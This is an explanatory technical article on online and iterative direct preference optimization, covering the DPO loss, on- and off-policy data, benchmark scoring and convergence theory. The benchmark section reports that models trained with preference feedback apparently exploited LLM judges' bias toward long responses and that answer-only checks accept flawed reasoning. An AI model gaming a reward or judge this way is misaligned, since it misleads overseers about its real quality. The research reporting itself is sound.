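# Iterative and online direct preference optimization

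## Direct preference optimization and its training data

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a reward model to score responses and then train the language model to earn high scores. DPO skips both the reward model and the reinforcement learning, and its original form uses a fixed set of pairs. Online and iterative DPO keep the same loss but collect new pairs as the model changes. The model being trained writes the responses, a labeler compares them, and the new pairs replace or join the old ones.

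### From preference pairs to a loss

A freshly pretrained language model continues text and does not reliably answer requests. Developers therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good example responses. Preference training usually starts from the resulting SFT model. The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. For a prompt $x$, it gives every possible response $y$ a probability $\pi(y|x)$, which is the product of the probabilities of the response's successive tokens (word pieces). These products are tiny, so calculations use their logarithms.

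Preference data exist because people find it hard to give a response an absolute grade and easier to say which of two is better. To turn such choices into something a model can learn from, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of one response beating another is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

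$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has about a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, acknowledge that this preference model may not capture the full complexity of human preference but call it a useful approximation. The model cannot represent a cycle, in which A tends to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A.

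Simply maximizing reward would be risky, because a reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was fitted to, and because the policy could collapse onto a few high-scoring responses. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

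The second expression is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy shifts probability onto responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Reinforcement learning is the standard way to pursue this goal. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples responses from the policy, scores them, and uses a learned value model to determine which did better than expected. It then changes the policy in small steps. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value model and scores each response against others to the same prompt. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists GRPO among the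 online methods.

DPO gets to the same goal by algebra. For any reward function, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

This is the reference model with the probability of each response scaled up or down according to its reward; the smaller $\beta$ is, the steeper the scaling. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless for text, so the formula is of little direct use. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead:

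$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The troublesome term now depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry probability uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, take the negative logarithm of the probability that the chosen response $y_w$ beats the rejected response $y_l$, and the result is the DPO loss for one pair:

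$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x).$$

Here $h(y)$ is the log-ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's. Training minimizes the average of this loss over the dataset. The KL penalty is no longer a separate term; *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the reference model in the ratios imposes the constraint implicitly. Offline DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, while PPO also needs a value model and a reward model.

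Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, settled on $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO after preliminary experiments. With this value, if training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response to 2 above its value under the reference model and lowered that of the rejected response to 3 below, the margin (the input to the logistic function) is $0.1 \times (2 + 3) = 0.5$. The loss is then $-\log\sigma(0.5)$, about 0.47. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every margin is zero and the loss is about 0.69.

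The gradient pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. Each pair is weighted by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which is about 0.38 in this example, compared with 0.5 at the start of training, and $\beta$ scales the whole gradient. Pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect, and pairs in the wrong order have the most. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

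The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. If the chosen response's log-ratio had fallen by 1 and the rejected one's by 6, the margin would still be 0.5, so the loss can fall even as the chosen response becomes less likely. A small $\beta$ also lets the policy move far from the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$, the two log-ratios must differ by about 29 before the implied probability that the chosen response wins reaches 95%.

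In the ideal case, with no optimization error, minimizing this loss gives the same policy as fitting a reward model and then maximizing its reward under the penalty. The guarantees that Rafailov and colleagues cite for their method also rest on assumptions about how the preference data are distributed, so they depend on where the pairs come from.

### Offline and online, on-policy and off-policy

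One can compute the DPO loss on any two responses, regardless of their source. In the original description of DPO, the reference model generates both responses and people label them. Rafailov and colleagues added that in practice people would rather reuse public datasets, and most open projects did. Dong and colleagues describe the typical DPO run as training on responses collected beforehand from other models, often strong proprietary ones such as ChatGPT.

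Two pairs of terms describe such data, and writers often blur them. Guo and colleagues define both for this setting:

- Learning is *offline* when the responses and labels exist before training begins and stay fixed. It is *online* when the current policy writes responses during training and a labeler compares them on the spot. The labeler may be a person, a reward model, a general language model prompted to act as judge, or a program that checks answers.
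- Learning is *on-policy* when both responses in a pair come from the current policy. It is *off-policy* when they come from a different model or from an earlier version of the policy.

Online and offline describe when the feedback arrives, while on-policy and off-policy describe whether the model being trained generated the text. Offline DPO is also off-policy, but off-policy training need not be offline, since one could mix old pairs into online training. In early 2024, Guo and colleagues thought this was rare.

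Under a strict definition of on-policy, pairs sampled from the SFT model become off-policy after the first update, because the policy is no longer the SFT model. This is impractically strict for training in large batches, and a looser usage also counts pairs from a very recent copy of the policy as on-policy. The looser sense suits iterative DPO, which samples and labels a large batch of pairs, trains on it, and then repeats the process with the updated policy. Online DPO samples fresh pairs at every training step.

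Guo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift between a fixed dataset and the policy being trained. An initial shift exists if the model that generated the dataset differs from the policy at the start of training. A gradual shift develops as training changes the policy, even if there was no initial shift.

Developers can reduce the initial shift before DPO begins. When the model that generated the data is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the chosen responses and using the result as both the reference model and the starting point. This brings the policy closer to the training data, but it does not prevent the gradual shift that occurs as DPO changes the policy. Only new samples can keep the data matched to the policy as it changes.

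Both shifts can be measured, but the published measurements are rough. For the initial shift, Guo and colleagues compared summaries written by GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, with summaries of the same texts by PaLM 2 S, a much stronger Google model. GPT-2 Large assigned clearly higher log-probabilities to its own summaries, both preferred and dispreferred, than to the PaLM summaries. This confirms the expected gap between one model's text and another's, but part of the gap may come from a difference in length, since total log-probability falls as a text gets longer. The two models are also so different that the comparison gives little indication of how large the shift is between closely related models.

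As evidence of the gradual shift, Dong and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues on training an assistant with reinforcement learning. In that paper, the policy's probability for a response was on average more than $e^{25}$ (roughly 70 billion) times the initial model's. The figure comes from PPO, not DPO, but its logarithm, 25, is of the same order as the log-ratio gap of 29 in the worked case above. Dong and colleagues conclude that a dataset collected in advance is unlikely to be enough to learn the optimal policy.

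### How researchers score the results

Researchers mostly compare versions of DPO on a handful of tests. The simplest measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which one model's response beats another's. A win rate of 50% means the two models are on par. The number is meaningful only if the baseline is known, since a 90% win rate against the SFT model is a much weaker result than 50% against a leading commercial system.

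AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the judge. The score is the judge's average probability of preferring the tested model's response. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) added the correction for length that most later papers report. They fit a logistic regression that explains the judge's preferences by the model's identity, the difference in length between the two responses, and the instruction's difficulty. They then set the length term to zero to estimate the win rate the model would have had if its responses were as long as the baseline's.

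Arena-Hard is a newer, harder benchmark. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built it from 200,000 prompts that users typed into Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two anonymous models. A language model rated the prompts for qualities such as specificity and technical accuracy, and 500 were selected. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo by default, compares each response twice with one from a March 2023 version of GPT-4, swapping their order the second time.

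MT-Bench is the oldest and smallest of these tests. It consists of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, on topics from writing and roleplay to mathematics and coding. Researchers usually report the average grade out of ten. Its small size makes it poor at distinguishing between models. When Li and colleagues scored 20 models, MT-Bench separated 22.6% of the pairs with non-overlapping confidence intervals, compared with 87.4% for Arena-Hard. A difference of a tenth of a point on MT-Bench is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

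A language model usually does the scoring on all of these tests, including the plain win rate, and these judges are decent proxies for people. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Guo and colleagues measured lower agreement, between 69% and 72% on three tasks, for Gemini Pro, the judge in their experiments.

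Length is the best-documented way to sway LLM judges. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list and padded each with a rephrased copy of the same list, adding no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 8.7% of the time. Better judges can still be swayed by length in subtler ways. When Dubois and colleagues instructed one GPT-4 model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its AlpacaEval score ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. Controlling for length narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

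The correction is only partial, as Claude 2.1's length-controlled score still rose from 18.2% under the concise instruction to 30.3% under the verbose one. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports a similar effect for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with DPO, whose length-controlled score varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length requested. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a terse answer can leave out something useful.

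On Arena-Hard, Li and colleagues raised the score of Llama 3.1 70B from 44.5 to 53.5 just by asking the model for more detail. Correcting for length and formatting, such as headers and bold text, eliminated the gain.

A judge's bias toward long responses matters more for preference training than for most uses of these benchmarks. If the labeler that marks the training pairs favors long responses, the policy will learn to write longer ones, and a judge with the same bias will count the change as an improvement. Dubois and colleagues found that open models that had gone through RLHF dropped the most places in the rankings under length control, and they read this as consistent with those models having exploited the bias.

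Responses to math problems can be checked without a judge. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve, with about 1,000 reserved for testing. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems at five levels of difficulty, with 5,000 reserved for testing. On both, a response scores only if its final answer is correct. On MATH, a program compares that answer with the reference after removing differences in notation, such as 0.5 for 1/2.

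The same kind of rule can label training pairs by marking a correct solution as chosen and a wrong one as rejected. Researchers call such a score a verifiable reward. Padding a solution does not raise its score. However, Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and a rule that checks only the last line accepts them.

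## How online and iterative DPO work

Online and iterative DPO both repeat a cycle of sampling, labeling and training. The cycle lasts one gradient step in online DPO and hundreds of steps or more in iterative DPO, where a run consists of a few cycles.

### Online DPO

Guo and colleagues called their version online AI feedback because the labeler was a language-model judge, but the procedure is the same for any labeler:

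1. Draw a prompt from a set of prompts.
2. Sample two responses to it from the current policy.
3. Ask the labeler which response is better, and mark the pair accordingly.
4. Compute the DPO loss on the pair, with the SFT model as the reference, and take one gradient step.

The next step starts from the updated policy and does not reuse the old pair. In practice, each step uses a batch of prompts, 128 in Guo and colleagues' experiments. At two responses per prompt, a run of 12,000 steps, about the length of their summarization runs, requires roughly 3 million sampled responses. Sampling must be somewhat random, because two identical responses have the same log-ratio and produce no gradient.

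The policy's parameters $\theta$ enter this procedure twice. They determine which responses the policy samples, and they also appear in the loss. Differentiating the expected loss in full would therefore give two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}[\ell_\theta] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \ell_\theta\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_\theta\,\nabla_\theta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y_1|x)\,\pi_\theta(y_2|x)\big)\big].$$

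The first term measures how the loss on a fixed pair changes with $\theta$. The second captures how a change in $\theta$ would alter the responses that the policy samples. Guo and colleagues drop the second term by placing a stop-gradient on sampling and labeling, so the training software treats the sampled text and its labels as constants. This leaves the ordinary DPO gradient, the same as for a pair from a fixed dataset.

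Keeping the second term would make the policy less likely to generate pairs on which its loss is high. Those are mostly the pairs it orders wrongly, where training has the most to correct. The term would also be noisy to estimate. Reinforcement learning cannot avoid this noise because $\theta$ affects its objective only through sampling, and PPO uses its value model to reduce it.

Each step of online DPO lowers the loss on the current pairs, and the next step uses different pairs. Because of the stop-gradient, these steps do not perform gradient descent on any single loss function.

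### Iterative DPO

Iterative DPO came slightly earlier. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, described it as a loop:

1. Train the policy with DPO on an existing set of preference pairs.
2. Sample several responses to each of a new set of prompts from the trained policy.
3. Score the responses with a reward model and form new pairs from the scores.
4. Train again on the old and new pairs together.

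Developers can repeat steps 2 to 4 any number of times; Xu, Lee and colleagues ran them once. The data do not change within a round, so the training is ordinary offline DPO.

Later recipes differ in which model each round starts from. Xu, Lee and colleagues went back to the SFT model every time and trained it on the enlarged set of pairs. Dong and colleagues continued from the previous round's model, which halved the training time with no observed loss of quality. The same saving follows if each of three rounds adds 20,000 pairs and the continuing model trains only on the new ones. It trains on 60,000 pairs in total, while a model that restarts each round trains on 20,000, then 40,000, then 60,000, or 120,000 in all. However, Dong and colleagues' algorithm as written trains on all the pairs collected so far in every round.

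Whether to keep old pairs is a separate choice. They become more off-policy with every round, but they may have scarce human labels, as the 10,000 original pairs did in Xu, Lee and colleagues' experiment. In *Just Say What You Want*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained each round only on the pairs generated for that round.

Developers must also decide how to divide the prompts among rounds. Dong and colleagues split 60,000 prompts evenly among three rounds. With two passes over each round's data and batches of 128, the policy takes at least 310 gradient steps before it generates new responses. Splitting the same prompts into more rounds would make each round smaller, so the pairs would come from a more recent policy. With one batch per round, the procedure becomes online DPO, and the 60,000 prompts would last about 470 rounds.

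*Humanline* (2025) describes a form between the two, in which the policy being trained writes the responses, but only once per round. It reports that sampling at every step was slower and more expensive and gave worse results. Each round starts by loading both the policy and the reference model from the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). Dong and colleagues instead keep the SFT model as the reference throughout.

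### Fixed and moving references

Under ideal conditions, the reference model is the only one of these choices that affects where training ends. Suppose that the policy can represent any distribution over responses, that pairs are unlimited, and that each round runs until the loss reaches its minimum. Suppose also that the labeler prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with the Bradley-Terry probability $p = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, so that it sometimes picks the response with the lower reward. If $m$ is the policy's margin in favor of $y_1$, the average loss on this pair is

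$$-p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m).$$

Its derivative with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m) - p$, which is zero exactly when $m = r_1 - r_2$. One policy gives every pair this margin, and it is the optimum of the penalized objective, $\pi \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$, where $\propto$ means "proportional to". This policy does not depend on how often each pair appears in the data, provided that every response has some chance of appearing. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that the DPO minimum is unique and that it is independent of the sampling only if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

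With a fixed reference, then, a second round of ideal training reaches the same policy as the first, whether it restarts from the SFT model, keeps old pairs or uses new prompts. Further rounds can help only where real training falls short of this ideal, such as when there are too few pairs or when earlier pairs missed the responses the policy now favors.

A moving reference changes the end point. If each round uses the previous round's final policy as its reference, every round multiplies the distribution by $\exp(r/\beta)$ again:

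$$\pi_t \propto \pi_{t-1}\exp(r/\beta) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi_T \propto \pi_0\exp(T\,r/\beta).$$

The starting model $\pi_0$ contributes the same factor regardless of the number of rounds, while the reward's coefficient in the exponent grows with each round. Running $T$ rounds with a moving reference therefore gives the same distribution as one round with a fixed reference and $\beta$ divided by $T$.

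The table gives the probability of the better of two responses that the starting model considers equally likely, with $\beta = 1$ and a reward gap of 0.5. The middle column uses a blend of the two references, proportional to $\pi_{t-1}^{1/2}\pi_0^{1/2}$.

| Rounds | Fixed reference | Half-moving reference | Moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 3 | 62% | 71% | 82% |
| 10 | 62% | 73% | 99% |

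The difference is clearer when the starting model favors the worse response. If it gives the better one a 10% chance, training with a fixed reference raises that chance to 15% in the first round, and later rounds leave it there. With a moving reference, the better response becomes the more likely one in the fifth round, at 58%.

Chen and colleagues study the full range of blends, raising the latest policy to the power $\alpha$ and the original reference to the power $1-\alpha$. Under the assumptions above, the reward term in the exponent approaches $r/(\beta(1-\alpha))$, so in the long run $\alpha = 0.5$ has the same effect as halving $\beta$, and $\alpha = 0.9$ has the same effect as dividing it by ten. Even slight anchoring to the original model eventually stops the drift, but if $\alpha$ is close to 1, the policy becomes very concentrated first.

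Even if lowering $\beta$ leads to the same place, moving the reference may make it easier to get there. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, analyze reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. A policy can move far from a fixed reference only if the penalty is weak. In the example they construct, a weak penalty lets the average reward rise while the probability of the best response falls almost to zero. Learning then nearly stops because the policy hardly ever produces that response. If the reference moves, the penalty can stay strong, and the policy reaches the optimum in a series of short steps. These results are for reinforcement learning and would need a separate proof for DPO.

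The main argument against a moving reference is that nothing limits how far the policy can drift. Chen and colleagues prove most of their results for identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO with a squared loss, and find the same qualitative behavior for DPO. When the reference fully follows the policy and preferences form a consistent ranking, the policy eventually puts all its probability on the top response. When preferences are cyclic, the policy can circle indefinitely. The same patterns appeared when they ran the updates on preferences derived from human ratings of four responses per prompt. These runs calculated distributions over the four responses without training a language model, so they show how the update rule behaves but not how quickly a real model would reach the same outcome.

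Errors can also build up across rounds. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that if noisy labels distort the policy in one round, that policy becomes the next round's reference and passes the error on. A fixed reference prevents errors from spreading this way, but a round that continues from the last model still inherits its weights.

### When the labeler is always certain

The derivation above depends on the labeler sometimes choosing the worse response. A response whose reward is higher by 0.5 must lose 38% of its comparisons, because only the frequency of those losses shows in the data how large the gap is. Most automatic labelers do not work this way. Dong and colleagues scored responses with a reward model and always preferred the higher score. Guo and colleagues did the same with a judge's scores, after showing it each pair in both orders and averaging to cancel any position bias. With either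 method, a score gap of 0.01 produces the same label as a gap of 5.

If the chosen response always wins, $p = 1$ and the loss on a pair is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. This falls from 0.69 at a margin of 0 to 0.007 at a margin of 5 and 0.00005 at a margin of 10, but it never reaches zero, so there is no finite margin at which training would naturally stop. In the two-response example, the probability of the better response approaches 100% regardless of the reward gap, $\beta$, or whether the reference moves. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the same danger, that DPO may regularize too weakly and converge to a policy that always gives one response.

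In practice, how far the policy moves depends on when training stops and on the learning rate. The coefficient $\beta$ still affects how quickly the gradient fades, because with a smaller $\beta$ the log-ratios must be further apart to give the same margin.

The choice of reference model also affects how strongly each round trains on distinctions the policy has already learned. Suppose that the policy ends a round with a margin of 3 on a certain kind of pair. With a fixed reference, similar pairs start the next round with a gradient weight of $\sigma(-3)$, about 0.05. If the reference is updated to the latest policy, their margin returns to zero and their weight to 0.5, about ten times as high. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) proposes updating the reference within a single DPO run, partly because the weights shrink during training. The update can be gradual, by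 making the reference a weighted average of its own parameters and the policy's, or abrupt, by replacing the reference with a copy of the policy every set number of steps.

Xu, Liu and colleagues, who moved the reference every round, had to lower the learning rate to $10^{-7}$ in the second round and $10^{-8}$ in the third. A renewed push at the start of each round would explain this, but they also modified the loss, so the cause is uncertain.

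Developers can restore a finite minimum by making the labels less certain. With a reward model, they can randomly label the first response the winner with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, or include the pair in both orders and weight each order by its probability. Random labeling works only if training includes many similar pairs, because each pair gets a single label, which the policy can memorize if it sees the pair repeatedly. Online DPO uses each pair once, so the policy has less opportunity to memorize its label.

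IPO changes the loss instead. In the form Guo and colleagues used, it penalizes the squared distance between the log-ratio gap and a target of $1/(2\beta)$, so overshooting the target increases the loss as much as falling short by the same amount. However, *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio between the two responses in a pair but does not keep the probability of either one close to its value under the reference model.

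### What has to run at the same time

Each step of online DPO needs a sampler (the policy generating text), a labeler and a trainer. If the labeler is a reward model or a judge, the hardware has to run three models throughout training: the policy, the reference model and the labeler. PPO adds a value model, and Dong and colleagues cite the memory needed for all four models as a reason open projects avoid PPO.

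Iterative DPO can do the same work in phases. Dong and colleagues generated 320,000 responses per round with vLLM, software for fast text generation. Developers can then load the reward model, score all the responses, and unload the model before training begins. Because the pairs and the reference model stay fixed within a round, developers can also compute the reference model's log-probabilities once and unload that model too, so only the policy must stay in memory.

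Separate phases leave time for slow labelers such as people, who can label a batch of pairs between rounds but not within a gradient step. Guo and colleagues considered human labeling during training prohibitively expensive. Developers can also test the model after each round, and Dong and colleagues' algorithm returns the policy from whichever round does best on a validation set.

Alternating between sampling and training at every step wastes computing time, because responses vary in length and a batch is complete only when the longest one ends. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a reinforcement learning system, notes that most of the processors sit idle until then. The sampler and trainer can instead run continuously on separate groups of processors, with the sampler pausing only to load new weights. This takes enough hardware for both at once, and the trainer works on responses from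 a slightly older copy of the policy. *LlamaRL* (2025), which describes a similar system, reports that the delay had a negligible effect after corrections for the mismatch, but those corrections were for reinforcement learning. An online DPO run on such a system would train on slightly off-policy pairs, as iterative DPO does for hundreds of steps at a time.

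## Theory of learning from the model's own samples

Under ideal conditions, the source of the preference pairs does not affect the result of DPO. But when the number of pairs is limited, the source determines how close training gets to the target policy, which is the optimum of the penalized objective. Theorists explain this through coverage, which measures how well the sampled responses represent those the target policy would give.

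### Coverage

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and the SFT model gives the better one a 1% chance. If the reward gap is 0.5 and $\beta = 0.1$, the target policy gives it a 60% chance. Of 1,000 pairs sampled from the SFT model, about 980 contain the same response twice and provide no information about the gap. In the remaining 20, the labeler picks the better response 62% of the time. An estimate of the gap from these 20 comparisons has a standard error of about 0.46. The target policy formula magnifies this error because it divides the gap by 0.1 and then exponentiates it. With an estimate within one standard error of the true gap, the trained policy could give the better response any probability between about 1% and 99%.

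Now suppose that the first round raises the better response to 20%. A thousand new pairs from this policy include about 320 useful comparisons. The standard error falls to 0.12, and the range narrows to between 32% and 83%. The new pairs are more informative because the policy now produces both responses often enough to compare them. If the first round had overshot to 99%, only about 20 of the next 1,000 pairs would contain both responses, no more than in the first round.

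Real responses almost never repeat word for word, so theorists usually describe each response by $d$ numerical features and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of them. Training data then cover a new response if they vary enough in the features that determine its reward.

As the policy moves away from a fixed dataset, the data covers the policy's responses less well. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate this with a reward model trained on the starting policy's responses. At first, its scores rise with the true reward. Once the policy produces responses unlike those in the data, the scores keep rising but the true reward no longer rises with them. In offline DPO, the log-ratios play the role of the reward model's scores. Xiong and colleagues state informally that offline DPO would need an infinite dataset covering every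 prompt and response to be sure of reaching the optimum.

### One policy to exploit, another to explore

Xiong and colleagues analyze a procedure that collects $m$ pairs in each of $T$ rounds and keeps the SFT model as the reference throughout. In every round, two policies each write one response to a prompt:

- The *main agent* exploits what is already known. It is the best policy under the penalized objective for the reward function that best fits all the labels so far.
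- The *enhancer* explores. It is the policy whose responses differ from the main agent's in the ways the data say least about, provided that the expected information is worth the KL divergence between the two policies.

The enhancer needs a measure of uncertainty. If $z$ is the difference between the features of two responses, Xiong and colleagues use

$$\|z\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} = \sqrt{z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z}, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_i z_i z_i^\top,$$

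where the sum runs over past pairs and $\lambda$ is a small constant. (Their algorithm divides the sum by the batch size.) With $\lambda = 1$ and $z$ of length one, the uncertainty is 1 if no past pair has varied in that direction and 0.1 if 99 pairs have varied in exactly that direction. It bounds how wrong a reward estimate that fits the old comparisons can be about a new one.

Their guarantee is that, with high probability, at least one round's main agent comes within about $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value of the penalized objective if

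$$m = \frac{d}{\gamma^2\varepsilon^2}, \qquad T \approx d, \qquad mT \approx \frac{d^2}{\gamma^2\varepsilon^2},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors in $T$ and $mT$. Halving the permitted error requires four times as many pairs per round but hardly any more rounds. Doubling $d$ doubles both the batch and the number of rounds. Because only one round is sure to be good, developers have to find it with a validation set.

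Here $d$ measures complexity by counting the independent ways in which rewards can vary. By a standard result, a new comparison can be highly uncertain given the earlier ones at most roughly $d$ times. The value of $d$ depends on the reward function, not on the size of the language model. Xiong and colleagues point out that a reward model for a simple quality such as politeness can be much smaller than the model that writes the text.

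The factor $\gamma$ reflects how little we learn from a lopsided comparison. If one response is far better than another, it wins nearly every time, so the labels look almost the same whether the gap is large or very large. The factor is $\gamma = 1/(2 + e^{B} + e^{-B})$, where $B$ is the maximum length of the reward's weight vector. Raising $B$ from 1 to 3 lowers $\gamma$ from 0.20 to 0.045 and multiplies the required number of pairs by about 19.

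For a neural network, the uncertainty has no simple formula, so Xiong and colleagues suggest substitutes for the enhancer. Developers can use a copy of the model from a different point in training, change the sampling temperature (which controls how random its outputs are), or sample $n$ responses from the main agent and keep the one with the highest reward. The KL divergence between this best-of-$n$ policy and the main agent is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.2 for $n = 8$, so the two stay close. None of these substitutes measures uncertainty, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

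Developers do not need an enhancer if they already have a dataset that covers both the reference model's responses and the target policy's. The reference model can write the second response in each new pair instead. Xiong and colleagues show that new pairs still help, because the main agent's responses add coverage near the target that the old data lack.

### Convergence without an exploring policy

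Most practical recipes have no enhancer and sample both responses from the current policy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can still work. It analyzes a form of iterative DPO that trains each round only on that round's $n$ pairs and keeps the starting model $\pi_0$ as a fixed reference.

They assume that every policy under consideration has the form

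$$\pi_\theta(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\exp\!\big(\theta^\top\phi(x,y)\big),$$

where $\phi$ gives the features of a response and $\theta$ their weights. The starting model has $\theta = 0$. The target policy has weights $\theta^*$ of length at most $R$, so $R$ limits how far it lies from the start. The labeler follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

Kim and colleagues define the coverage of the target by another policy as the smallest number $C$ such that, in every direction, the variance of the response features under the target is at most $C$ times their variance under the other policy. A small $C$ means good coverage. In the two-response example, the variance is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ under the target and $0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.0099$ under the SFT model, so $C$ is about 24. The two policies would produce useful pairs in the same ratio, 480 to 20 per thousand. $C(r)$ is the largest $C$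 for any policy within distance $r$ of the target, and it can be as high as $e^{2r}$.

Kim and colleagues prove that, for methods that use only pairs from the starting policy, the worst-case error in the weights shrinks no faster than $\sqrt{C(R)/n}$. Poor coverage at the start therefore increases the number of pairs needed for every later improvement.

Iterative DPO can escape this limit. Kim and colleagues show that if a round starts at distance $r_k$ from the target, it ends at a distance $r_{k+1}$ that satisfies

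$$r_{k+1}^2 \propto \frac{C(r_k)}{n}.$$

A policy closer to the target has better coverage, so the next batch gives a more accurate estimate and brings the policy closer still. This cycle starts only if the first batch is large enough to bring the policy nearer to the target, which requires $n$ to exceed a threshold proportional to $C(R)$. The cycle also requires two milder conditions, that the target's responses vary in every feature direction and that $C(r)$ grows regularly with distance. The bound $e^{2r}$ satisfies the growth condition.

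Above the threshold, the squared error after $K$ rounds is at most about

$$\max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{n},\; R^2\eta^{2K}\right),$$

where $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1, and smaller values require larger batches. The second quantity shrinks exponentially with each round. The first is a floor set by the batch size, and it no longer contains $C(R)$. To bring the error down to $\varepsilon$, offline DPO needs on the order of $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ pairs. Iterative DPO needs about $\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ rounds, each with the larger of $C(R)$ and $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ pairs.

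For example, let $C(R) = 1{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Without the constants and smaller factors, offline DPO needs 100,000 pairs, and iterative DPO needs four rounds of 2,500. The constants are large enough that these numbers indicate only relative sample sizes. The comparison also assumes that $\beta$ is about $1/R$, which keeps the rewards bounded.

More rounds do not lower the floor of $R^2/n$, because each round discards the earlier pairs. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest labeling more pairs early, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when precision matters. They also propose drawing half of each batch from a fixed distribution designed to vary the features as evenly as possible. In theory, this removes the dependence on starting coverage and needs only two rounds. But constructing this distribution requires solving an optimization problem over the possible responses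 to every prompt, and they do not use it in their language-model experiments.

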